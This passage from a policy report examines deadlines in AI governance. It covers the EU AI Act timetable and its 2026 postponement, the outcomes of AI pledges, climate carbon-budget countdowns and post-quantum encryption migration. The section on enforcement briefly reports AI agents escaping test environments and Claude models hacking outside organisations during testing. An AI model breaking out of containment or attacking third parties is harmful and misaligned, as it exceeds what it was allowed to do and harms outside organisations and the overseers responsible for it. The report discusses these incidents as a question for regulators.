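| Anthropic's appeal, 2024 | Governments in general | Transparency rules, and incentives left open | None | Laws in three states, no federal law |
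| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | States, acting by consensus | A binding treaty | Review conference | No treaty; talks until 2028 |
| Seoul pledge, 2024 | Each company that signed | A published framework | Paris summit and outside counts | 12 of 20 within about a month |
| OpenAI's alignment goal, 2023 | One team, until May 2024 | "Core" problems solved, with no test | None | Team closed after ten months |
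| Amodei's interpretability goal, 2025 | One team | "Most" problems detected, with no test | None | New priorities; date still to come |

The Seoul pledge is the only one with a clear owner, product and check, and it did best. It was also the easiest to keep. A company can write a document in a few weeks if it has to, whereas solving alignment or persuading Russia to accept a weapons ban may be impossible by any date. Companies presumably agreed to the Seoul date because they knew they could meet it. So the pledge's success doesn't prove that the same three features would be enough to achieve a harder goal on time.

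The weapons talks are a fairer comparison, because the same countries worked on the same subject to the same deadline. They produced the text that the expert group's mandate called for, but not the treaty, which several military powers opposed. Having a specific goal and a fixed conference date made the failure to produce a treaty obvious, but it did not get those governments to agree.

OpenAI's promise failed even though a team with a budget was responsible for it. The team depended on the company's leaders for computing power, and outsiders couldn't see whether it was getting the promised 20%. If OpenAI had published the team's share every few months, outsiders would have learned of the shortfall well before the team's leaders resigned. Anthropic could still do something similar for interpretability before the end of 2027, for example by reporting how often its tools find planted flaws.

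Six well-known cases are too few to measure how much each feature matters, but they give some reason to doubt that a better forecast makes a deadline more effective. Anthropic's warning about hacking came true within the two to three years it had given, but Congress had no law ready when Mythos appeared. The Seoul companies had an upcoming summit to attend but no forecast.

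## How do the EU AI Act's dates compare with capability forecasts?

Neither the original dates in the European Union's AI Act nor the new ones set by a later amendment came from a forecast of AI progress. Unlike dates that campaigners ask for or companies set for themselves, the Act's dates are law, and authorities can fine companies that miss them. However, the amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months, six days before most of them were due to start. It did not postpone the duties on developers of the most advanced models.

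### The timetable after the July 2026 amendment

The Act bans a few practices, such as using AI to manipulate people in harmful ways. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in sensitive areas like hiring and border control and those built into products like lifts and toys. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots and AI agents, have separate duties. Developers of the most advanced of these models have extra duties, which are the part of the Act that bears on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day.

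The table gives the dates as they stand after the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful practices | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; labels for chatbots and deepfakes | Unchanged |
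| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | New rule |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of generators launched before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models launched before August 2025 | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and border control | 2 August 2026 |
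| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems that public authorities already use | Unchanged |

The Commission must also review parts of the Act by August 2028 and August 2029, according to the copy of recital 174 published by the consultancy DATUREX.

If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk system before its compliance date, it can keep selling that type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. The 16-month delay left job applicants without protection for longer and gave companies more time to launch tools that may never have to comply.

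### How lawmakers chose the original dates

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 and wanted it to apply 24 months after entering into force. The Council, which represents national governments, preferred 36 months, according to Inside Privacy. The final text kept 24 months as the general rule. The EU published the law on 12 July 2024 and it entered into force 20 days later, which made the general application date 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

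Lawmakers counted the Act's deadlines from its publication, so administrative delay alone could move them. In March 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, projected publication in May and the first bans in December. The Act was not published until July, so the bans began in February 2025.

*Recital 179*, in the Act's preamble, explains why some parts applied before the general date. Lawmakers wanted the bans early because the risks were unacceptable and because a ban could affect civil lawsuits before any regulator was ready to enforce it. Governing bodies and product assessors had to be working before companies needed them. Duties for general-purpose models started a year before the general date "given the rapid pace of technological advancements" and of the models' adoption.

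That remark about pace is the closest the lawmakers came to a forecast, but they were describing progress they had already seen and didn't name any capability that the duties should come before. The 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models. In late 2022 the Council still planned to leave the details to a later act, which would take effect 18 months after the main law's adoption. Lawmakers put the duties into the Act itself only as generative AI spread.

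Late technical standards, which is what the EU had in 2025, would have changed these dates, but a forecaster's new median estimate of when a capability will arrive would not have.

### The proposal to wait for the standards

Before the high-risk rules could run smoothly, European standards bodies had to write harmonised standards, and national governments had to appoint authorities and approve the bodies that assess products. Harmonised standards are technical specifications, and a company that follows them can presume it complies with the law. Without one, a company has to decide for itself how accurate or robust a hiring tool needs to be, and finds out later whether the regulator agrees. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act implementation timeline* (June 2025) still listed standards as yet to come.

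The Commission asked for views in September and October 2025. Several business groups wanted later dates for the high-risk rules, while campaign groups and members of the public disputed the need for a delay. Small firms mostly asked for guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law, according to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI (an omnibus is a single law that amends several others). It replaced the fixed start date with a trigger and a backstop date. The high-risk rules would start some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available, or on the backstop date if that came first:

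start for high-risk uses = the earlier of (confirmation + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

start for products = the earlier of (confirmation + 12 months) and 2 August 2028

For example, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the tools were ready, the rules for AI used in hiring would have started on 1 September 2027 and those for AI used in lifts on 1 March 2028. If it had not confirmed this by 2 June 2027, the hiring rules would have started on the backstop date.

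The Commission estimated that the new timing would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. Some of the groups it consulted disputed this.

### Why Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates

Business groups disagreed about what should trigger the rules. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the rules to wait for standards and official guidance, because its members could not rely on anything else. The telecoms groups Connect Europe and GSMA wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed deadlines on the two dates the Commission had proposed as backstops.

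The Council chose those two fixed dates on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees did the same on 18 March, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The EU published the law on 24 July and, because the matter was urgent, brought it into force three days later.

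Predictability is the main argument for fixed dates. Under the trigger, a company selling hiring software might have had only six months' notice, and it could not have planned a product launch without guessing when standards bodies would finish and when the Commission would declare itself satisfied. In the amendment's preamble, lawmakers justified the postponement by saying that standards and authorities were late. They also asked the Commission to have the supporting tools ready in time, to provide legal certainty and avoid further delays. The Commission, which had proposed the trigger, welcomed the fixed dates as a clear timeline in its press release *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026).

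The trigger's supporters were right that a fixed date can arrive before the standards do, as nearly happened in August 2026. Lawmakers then have to postpone the date again or enforce rules that companies struggle to interpret. But the Commission's backstops had the same weakness, since the rules would have applied on those dates even without standards. When Parliament and the Council made the backstops the start dates, they gave up only the chance of an earlier start. Even if the Commission had declared the tools ready on the day the amendment took effect, the hiring rules would have begun in late January 2027, about ten months earlier than they now will. A gain that large was unlikely because the standards were so late.

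Civil-society groups objected to the whole package more than to the choice between a trigger and a date. Shortly before the proposal came out, a coalition of campaigners and trade unions called for a halt to any reopening of the Act. The consumer organisation BEUC and Corporate Europe Observatory both criticised the delay, and the latter joined LobbyControl in calling the package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". Campaigners also opposed the Commission's plan to let companies skip registering systems they had judged not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept a simplified registration duty but still delayed the dates.

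The Commission proposed giving developers of existing generators six more months to mark AI-made content, but Parliament and the Council cut this to four. They also added a ban on sexual images made without consent. The Council proposed the ban in March 2026, and it has applied since 2 December, less than nine months later. Lawmakers were responding to "nudification" apps already in use, so they needed neither a forecast nor a new technical standard.

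### The Act's dates beside the forecasts

The next table shows which rules would be in force at each of the arrival dates that forecasters currently give.

| Threshold and forecast | Rules in force by then | Rules still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, median October 2027 | Bans, labelling, duties on general-purpose models and the powers to enforce them | High-risk uses, two months later; products, ten months later |
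| Superhuman AI Researcher, probably during 2027 | The same, plus high-risk uses if it arrives in December | Products, and probably high-risk uses |
| Top-expert AI, 35–65% chance before 2028 | The same, plus high-risk uses from December 2027 | Products, if it arrives before August 2028 |
| Superintelligence, late 2027 to mid-2030s | All the rules on general-purpose models | Products, on the earliest estimates |

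The duties on general-purpose models began more than two years before the median forecast date for the Automated Coder, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began 14 months before it. Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules would also have started before that date, by 14 months for hiring tools and by two months for lifts. The postponement moved both start dates to after the median.

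EU policymakers could not easily have predicted this from the forecasts of the time. In December 2025, a month after the Commission's proposal, even Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029, well after both of the new high-risk dates. The forecasts then moved earlier by more than two years, while the legal dates stayed the same. Another revision could reverse the order again.

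For hiring tools and lifts, it hardly matters whether the rules apply before or after the Automated Coder arrives. Hiring software can discriminate whether or not an AI company has automated its programmers, and the rules will still be useful afterwards. The delay hurts people whom such software judges before December 2027, and it would hurt them just as much if the Automated Coder were decades away. A forecast would therefore be a poor basis for these dates. The standards are a better basis, even though waiting for them rewards slow work.

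Both groups of rules can apply to the same company. A frontier company that sells a hiring tool built on its own model benefits from the postponement like any other seller, but the July amendment did not postpone the company's duties to assess and reduce the risks of the model itself.

### Is the Act too slow for frontier AI?

Critics of the Act's speed can point out that the Commission proposed it in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. If lawmakers began a new law in December 2026 and took equally long, it would take full effect in early 2032. That is more than four years after the median forecast for the Automated Coder, far too late for a measure meant to precede it.

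But the EU could amend the existing Act instead of starting again. The omnibus took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force, because lawmakers were amending an existing law and the old deadline of 2 August was close. At that pace, a narrow amendment proposed in January 2027 could be in force by about September, just before the October median. It is far from certain, though, that lawmakers would agree as quickly on restricting the leading AI companies as they did on a postponement that most businesses wanted.

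The frontier rules already in force require developers of the most advanced models to address dangers that include chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These are three of the six dangers on which the red lines workshops converged. The duties apply to a new model as soon as it is capable enough, so lawmakers don't have to set a new date. Models launched before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes, but Anthropic's Mythos launched too late to qualify.

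The frontier rules stayed on schedule partly because the Commission's AI Office enforces them alone, whereas most of the high-risk rules depend on authorities in every member state. Developers could also use a code of practice in place of formal standards. The code was published in July 2025 instead of May, but the duties began in August as planned.

When the Act became law, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter described its treatment of general-purpose AI models as a shift from reacting to AI towards anticipating it (*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, 2024). They thought this might ease the worry that regulators always lag behind, but questioned how enforceable the rules were and how long they would stay relevant. The events of 2026 have tested the rules' enforceability before their long-term relevance.

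### Mythos and the agents that escaped

For a year after August 2025, developers had duties that the AI Office could not enforce. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office could engage with them only informally. During this period, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, which has unprecedented hacking abilities.

The Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model but could only ask for it. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its new models. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.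 Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported at the end of May that officials were about to visit San Francisco to ask again. Anthropic agreed in June after months of EU efforts, according to The Next Web.

The approaching date may have helped, since Anthropic knew that within two months the Commission could demand what it was then requesting. Anthropic also faced other pressures, including the American government's restrictions on Mythos-class models that month. A model with the abilities the rules were meant to cover still arrived about four months before anyone could enforce them. If lawmakers had given the AI Office its powers when the duties began, it could have demanded access in April.

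The next incidents came just before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three outside organisations during testing. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were already talking to both companies on 31 July. On the same day, Fortune (2026) described a new enforcement team and an expansion of the AI Office.

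The Commission moved fairly quickly after 2 August, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide by 26 August. This was its first regulatory step under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Companies can be fined for refusing a request. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the Office's requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, officials want to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

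Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations may open in December 2026 or January 2027 and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. If the investigations open in January, about six months will have passed since the incidents, and the median forecast for the Automated Coder, October 2027, will be nine months away. Six months is respectable for a regulator with new powers, but the forecasts have changed faster.

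The Commission faces a harder problem than timing, which is deciding whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the law applies to models that escape from a test environment. The Act exempts research, and lawyers argue that the exemption covers testing, which both companies were doing when their agents escaped. People familiar with the Commission's plans told reporters that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

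The outcome matters because the first Automated Coder will probably exist inside an AI company before customers can buy it, and the company will probably use it first for its own research. If the lawyers are right, the company could use it for months in work that the Act exempts, and starting the frontier duties two years before the median forecast would make little difference. To cover that period, lawmakers would have to narrow the exemption. Even if the change passed as quickly as the omnibus, they would need to propose it by about February 2027 to have it in force by October.

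## What does climate policy's experience with carbon-budget deadlines show?

The best-known deadlines in climate policy come from forecasts, unlike the dates in the EU AI Act. Scientists estimate how much more greenhouse gas people can emit before warming passes a chosen limit, and campaigners turn the estimate into a countdown of months or years. Three of these countdowns became famous between 2008 and 2018. Two have run out and the third ends in 2030, so they offer a longer record than anything in AI governance.

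### From a temperature limit to a number of years

Long-term warming from carbon dioxide (CO2) rises almost in a straight line with the total amount that people have ever emitted. A temperature limit therefore implies a maximum total. Subtracting what people have already emitted leaves the remaining carbon budget, which gives the time left:

years left = remaining budget ÷ yearly emissions

In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) give their yearly estimate of how much more CO2 the world can emit before warming exceeds a given limit. They use the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Their main limit is 1.5 °C above the 1850–1900 average, which governments promised in the 2015 Paris Agreement to try not to exceed. Human activity caused an average of 1.24 °C of warming over 2016–2025,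 and they expect changes in other pollutants to add 0.10 °C, which leaves 0.16 °C for CO2. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 causes about 0.45 °C of warming, so the world could emit about 360 billion tonnes, counting from the middle of that decade. It has since emitted 213 billion, and they subtract another 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost.

The published result is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, slightly less than these rounded figures give. Emissions at the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year would use this up in a little over three years, by early 2029. Warming should reach 1.5 °C around 2030 if it keeps rising from its 2025 level of 1.37 °C at the present 0.27 °C per decade.

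Early 2029 is also a median, because a budget of 130 billion tonnes gives only an even chance of staying below the limit. For an 83% chance, the budget at the start of 2026 was 30 billion tonnes, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory*, and the world used that up by about September. In IGCC's policymaker briefing, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), the budget for 1.7 °C lasts about 12 years. The same physics can therefore support a deadline in 2026, 2029 or the late 2030s. Rogelj (2021), in *A deep dive into the IPCC’s updated carbon budget numbers*, calls the choices of limit and probability "normative", meaning value judgements.

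### How the estimate moved

The table shows successive estimates of the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Every run-out date is based on emissions of 42 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so that the estimates are comparable.

| Estimate | Counted from the start of | Budget, billion tonnes | Runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2013 | 2018 | 268 | Mid-2024 |
| IPCC, 2018 | 2018 | 580 | Late 2031 |
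| IPCC, 2021 | 2020 | 500 | Late 2031 |
| Journal paper, 2023 | 2023 | 250 | End of 2028 |
| Annual update | 2024 | 200 | Autumn 2028 |
| Annual update | 2025 | 130 | Early 2028 |
| Annual update | 2026 | 130 | Early 2029 |

The largest move came in 2018, when the IPCC more than doubled the budget and the run-out date moved by over seven years. By comparison, Lifland's median forecast for top-expert AI moved by only four years during 2025. The IPCC's revision came from a change in method, not in the climate. Hausfather (2018) explains in *Why the IPCC 1.5C report expanded the carbon budget* that the 2013 budget came from about 20 climate models that got the past slightly wrong. On average, they put emissions since 1860 at 1,989 billion tonnes, while the best estimate was about 2,267 billion, so they showed too much warming per tonne. They also ran about 0.1 °C warmer than the wider set of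 models, which made the budget about 200 billion tonnes too small. In 2018 the IPCC used observed temperatures and emissions instead of the models' version of the past.

The 2021 figure of 500 billion tonnes is almost exactly the 2018 figure minus two years of emissions. Rogelj, who has worked on the IPCC's budgets since the early 2010s, shows that this stability was partly luck. The IPCC had reassessed all five components of the calculation: warming to date, warming per tonne, warming after emissions stop, the effect of other pollutants, and feedbacks. A slightly lower estimate of past warming added about 65 billion tonnes to the budget, while feedbacks reduced it. The many changes to the estimates for other pollutants happened to cancel out. The range around the central figure was still 300 to 900 billion tonnes, which would run out between 2027 and 2041 at 42 billion tonnes a year.

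From there the budget fell by about 370 billion tonnes in six years. Forster and colleagues attribute about 250 billion of this to emissions. Improved models removed about 100 billion more, because they showed that sooty and sulphurous air pollution had been hiding more warming than scientists thought, which cleaner air will reveal. Newer emission scenarios and the exceptionally warm recent years account for the rest, so roughly a third of the fall came from reassessment. Most of that reassessment had happened by January 2023, when *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets* put the remaining budget at 250 billion tonnes. An online *Book review* of the next annual update gives 200 billion from the start of 2024.

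In the last row of the table, the budget is 130 billion tonnes both before and after 2025, even though people emitted about 42 billion tonnes that year. Climate Change Tracker explains that the estimate of human-caused warming rose less than expected. Forster and colleagues attribute part of this to a new version of one temperature dataset, which slightly lowered the estimate of past warming. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, lowering the estimate by 0.01 °C adds about 22 billion tonnes to the budget, or half a year of emissions.

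Climate Analytics (2018) questioned whether a carbon budget is still informative once its uncertainties are as large as the budget itself. The budget for 1.5 °C has reached that point. It is 130 billion tonnes, but could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower depending on how far countries cut methane and other pollutants. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in 2023 concluded that governments should not derive national budgets from the global one, because they cannot change policy every time scientists recalculate it.

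### The 100 months, 2008

In August 2008 the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, began a 100-month countdown. After that, according to its *One Hundred Months* (2008), people would no longer be likely to avert potentially irreversible climate change. The campaign based its deadline on the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, not on a carbon budget. Carbon Brief's *Can we estimate the tipping point into irreversible climate change?* (2012) explains the method. An earlier analysis had found that the world would be unlikely to hold warming to 2 °C if the concentration of all greenhouse gases together rose above 400 parts per million. The campaigners assumed that emissions would grow by 3.3% a year, allowed for some feedbacks, and calculated that the concentration would reach that level in December 2016.

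The campaign's website turned this into a ticking clock and a "point of no return", a much stronger claim than "no longer likely". An article carried by Common Dreams (2008) on the day of the launch called the claim "pretty dramatic" and noted that the campaign had done no new modelling to support it. Even Joe Smith, an academic who signed an open letter marking the campaign's halfway point in 2012, said he didn't think climate science could put a number on when the world passes a critical threshold.

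When the clock stopped, Andrew Simms, who had led the campaign, asked climate scientists whether the world would meet the 2 °C target. None thought it likely, though two said it was still possible (The Real News Network, *A cat in hell's chance*). A companion piece from Simms's organisation, the New Weather Institute's *'A cat in hell's chance'* (2017), recalled that it had "all seemed so simple in 2008". In *Crossing the Carbon Rubicon* (2017), Simms acknowledged that nobody knows exactly where the line in the atmosphere lies.

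The scientists' answers seem to support the original claim, but they were probably judging whether governments would use the remaining time, as well as what was physically possible. Staying below 2 °C was still physically possible after the clock reached zero in December 2016. At the start of 2024, seven years later, the budget for a 67% chance of doing so was still 900 billion tonnes, or more than 20 years of emissions.

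### Three years to 2020

The next countdown had better science and a clearer list of tasks. In June 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had overseen the Paris Agreement as the UN's climate chief, argued with Schellnhuber and colleagues in *Three years to safeguard our climate* that global emissions had to start falling by 2020. If emissions rose or even stayed level after that, they wrote, the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable" (quoted in The B Team, *Christiana Figueres*, 2017). The moment looked promising because CO2 emissions had been flat for three years (Carbon Brief, *Mission 2020*).

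Rahmstorf and Levermann (2017), in *Why global emissions must peak by 2020*, also thought the Paris goals were realistic only if emissions peaked by that year. A later peak requires steeper cuts afterwards. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, they average half their starting rate, so the carbon budget lasts twice as long as it would at constant emissions. By the IPCC's 2021 figure, a world that began cutting at the start of 2020 had about 24 years to reach zero. A world that begins at the start of 2026 has about six. Power stations and steelworks usually last much longer than that, so the second schedule would mean closing many of them early.

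The article set targets for six sectors, so the results could be checked. Jesse Reynolds, a specialist in environmental law, checked them in *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (Legal Planet, 2020).

| Target for 2020 | Latest figure in June 2020 |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply 30% of electricity | 26.4% in 2019 |
| Electric vehicles make up 15% of new car sales | 2.6% in 2019 |
| Cities upgrade 3% of buildings a year to near-zero emissions | Under 1.5% renovated to any standard |
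| $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion in 2018 |
| More than $810 billion a year in green bonds | Perhaps $255 billion in 2019 |

Reynolds found that the world had met none of the targets. Emissions fell in 2020 only because of the pandemic, and by mid-June they had risen back to 5% below their 2019 average. Greenhouse gas emissions reached a record high in 2024.

The warning has held up fairly well for 1.5 °C, which the world is on course to pass around 2030, but it was too strong for 2 °C, for which the remaining budget is still large. Reynolds also pointed out that the warning included no direct consequence for missing the targets and was hedged with words like "almost". That made the claim more defensible in 2020 but left readers without an answer to what should happen next.

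### Twelve years to 2030

In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on 1.5 °C, and *The Guardian* reported that the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. The number has two possible origins. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace it to the report's projection that warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052, then 12 to 34 years away. Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, trace it to the report's finding that emissions had to fall by about half by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5 °C.

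The projection is an estimate of when the world will reach the limit if nothing changes, and 12 years is the early end of its range. The deadline is the date by which people must have acted. The slogan merged the two, so many people took it to mean that catastrophe would arrive in 2030.

Forster and colleagues' central estimate is now that warming will reach 1.5 °C around 2030, the early end of the projection. CO2 emissions were still about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, and making the required cut by halving them in the four years left would take something like an economic collapse. The forecast behind the slogan was good, if anything a little cautious, but it was not enough to make governments act on it.

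### The case against climate deadlines

Asayama and colleagues object to all such countdowns. In 1992 governments promised to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Over the following decades diplomats expressed "dangerous" as a temperature, scientists converted the temperature into a carbon budget, and campaigners converted the budget into a date. Asayama and colleagues accept that people grasp time more easily than gigatonnes, but they think the date creates the illusion of a cliff edge, and that policymakers under pressure will be tempted to extend the deadline instead of meeting it.

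One way to put off a carbon-budget deadline is to "overshoot", letting warming pass the limit and bringing it back down later by removing CO2 from the air. Another is solar geoengineering, reflecting sunlight to cool the planet while emissions continue. Both gain time but require large-scale carbon removal later.

Hausfather's account of the 2018 report solidly supports this objection, because it shows that modellers had in effect extended the deadline before any politician asked them to. The carbon budget for a 66% chance of staying below 1.5 °C was 420 billion tonnes. Nearly all the report's scenarios aiming for that limit used far more, between 800 and 1,600 billion tonnes by 2100, and relied on carbon removal to cover the excess. In some of them, warming reached 1.8 °C before falling again.

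Asayama and colleagues offer less evidence for their other objections. They fear that people with other aims could use the language of emergency to justify geoengineering or authoritarian rule, but they give no example. They argue that missed deadlines will make climate scientists look as if they raised a false alarm, because the damage is more likely to be gradual than sudden. Reynolds agrees, citing the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction of mass starvation in the 1970s and Al Gore's ten-year warning of 2006. He adds that supporters may despair when a deadline passes and that opponents use it against them. Neither Reynolds nor Asayama and colleagues measured whether trust fell. Asayama and colleagues also warn that focusing on a single number crowds out questions such as whether a policy is fair, and that alarm appeals mainly to people who are already worried.

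*Threshold, budget and deadline* (Asayama, 2021) extends the criticism to all three ideas in its title, arguing that they present the world as having too little space and time left. This encourages experts to manage the climate as a technical problem and makes it harder to imagine a future beyond the limit. Asayama would rather describe climate change as a predicament that could lead people to reimagine how they live. That may be a healthier way to think about the century, but a minister can't use it to set a closing date for a coal plant.

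Revisions that give people more time also pose a problem. Oliver Geden, a policy researcher and co-author of the 2019 article, told Hausfather that the larger 2018 budget would confirm policymakers' belief that it is always "five minutes to midnight", and that they would not treat it as a chance to do more.

### What the deadlines helped to bring about

Wagner and Samaras, replying in *The New York Times* in September 2019, called the 12-year deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right". They agreed that the world would not end in 2030, and quoted the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who compares climate change to a slope instead of a cliff. They defended the date because replacing equipment takes a long time. The average car on the road is about 12 years old, so a car sold in 2020 could still be running in 2040, and a few American coal plants from the 1950s were still producing electricity.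 In their view, a target about a decade away was close enough to hold attention and far enough away for replacing equipment to make a difference. On this argument, a date around 2030 would have made sense even if the estimated carbon budget had been somewhat different.

The deadlines also had political effects. Asayama and colleagues themselves write that the 12-year headlines sparked calls for radical action, citing the Green New Deal proposal in the United States, the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion's civil disobedience and the UK parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. This probably overstates the headlines' effect, since Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the report. But the 12-year slogan gave the movements a shared demand, and they grew quickly after it appeared.

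Carbon budgets had a more lasting effect, because they were a key rationale for net-zero targets, as Carbon Brief's *Refining the remaining 1.5C ‘carbon budget’* notes. If warming is proportional to total emissions, it can stop only when net emissions reach zero. That conclusion depends on the linear relationship and hardly at all on the size of the budget. Hausfather emphasised that the advice to reach net zero by mid-century stayed the same when, in 2018, the IPCC more than tripled its budget for a 66% chance of limiting warming to 1.5C.

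None of this has yet brought emissions down. According to IGCC's briefing, they rose by about 3.3% between 2019 and 2024, more slowly than in earlier decades. It is hard to say how much of the slowdown came from campaigns and how much from cheaper solar panels and weaker growth.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Climate forecasters can measure how emissions relate to warming, whereas nobody knows what time horizon or coding speed-up corresponds to an Automated Coder. They also have a temperature limit that governments have agreed on, although the Paris Agreement doesn't define how to measure the temperature or what chance of success to aim for. Hausfather shows that the choice of temperature measure alone changed the 2018 budget from 570 to 420 billion tonnes, a difference of nearly four years of emissions. AI thresholds are much vaguer, and no group of governments has adopted one.

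If a deadline with both advantages could shift by seven years because scientists corrected their method, legislators should expect AI forecasts to shift at least as much. METR's finding that changing one assumption could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 suggests that the shifts could be much larger. The IPCC's example also shows how to make a shift less damaging. Rogelj could say which of five components had changed and by how much, so readers could tell a correction from a change in the world. Most AI campaigns that have set dates did not publish a calculation that would let readers do this.

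Climate policy's experience also supports basing deadlines on lead time, as Wagner and Samaras do, and looking for measures that are needed whatever the forecast. The AI counterpart of net zero might be research on verifying what happens inside data centres, which a treaty would need whether it came in 2029 or 2039. Measurable milestones are worth copying too. Reynolds could check the 2017 targets one by one, which nobody could do with a tipping point, and the failure to meet them provided useful information about each sector.

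Asayama and colleagues' worry about extending deadlines also applies to AI, although the method would differ. Governments cannot remove a dangerous capability as they might remove CO2, so crossing a threshold first and making the system safe afterwards would be much riskier than exceeding a carbon budget and removing the CO2 later. A company could also declare that its system falls just short of the threshold, which is easier when the threshold is loosely defined.

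It is never too late to act on climate change, because every tonne of CO2 that people avoid emitting reduces the damage, even after warming passes 1.5 °C. This is only partly true of AI governance. A reporting rule for AI companies would still have some value if it came late, but a ban on building superintelligence may be useless once someone has built it. The criticism that deadlines exaggerate the danger of being late therefore applies much less to such a ban.

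The annual climate updates depend on more than 40 global datasets that outside scientists can examine. IGCC warns that funding cuts threaten many of them, including data from several NASA satellites. AI forecasters update their estimates more often, but their most important evidence in November came from METR's partly redacted assessment of one company. To publish a similar yearly estimate for AI, forecasters would need the leading companies to disclose comparable figures on their research pace each year, and no law yet requires this.

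## What does the switch to quantum-safe encryption show?

The deadlines for replacing today's encryption are binding and based on a forecast, unlike the EU AI Act's dates, which don't come from a forecast, and climate countdowns, which aren't binding. Governments expect that someone will eventually build a quantum computer able to break that encryption, and the United States has ordered its own agencies to switch before that happens.

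A quantum computer uses quantum physics to solve a few kinds of mathematical problem much faster than an ordinary computer can. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the methods that protect most internet traffic, rely on two of those problems being hard to solve. They let two computers agree on a secret key over an open line (key establishment) and prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software (digital signatures). The threshold here is a quantum computer powerful enough to break both methods. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies that nobody is known to have one, but that steady progress may produce one "in the coming decade" (Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

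### Mosca's inequality

Most safeguards are on time if they are in force before the threat arrives. Encryption has to be earlier, because a spy can copy encrypted messages today, store them and read them once the machine exists. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Migration is already late if

x + y > z

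where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to migrate, and z is the number of years until the machine exists. The start-date sum for an ordinary deadline subtracts only the lead time, y, from the arrival date. Mosca's version also subtracts x.

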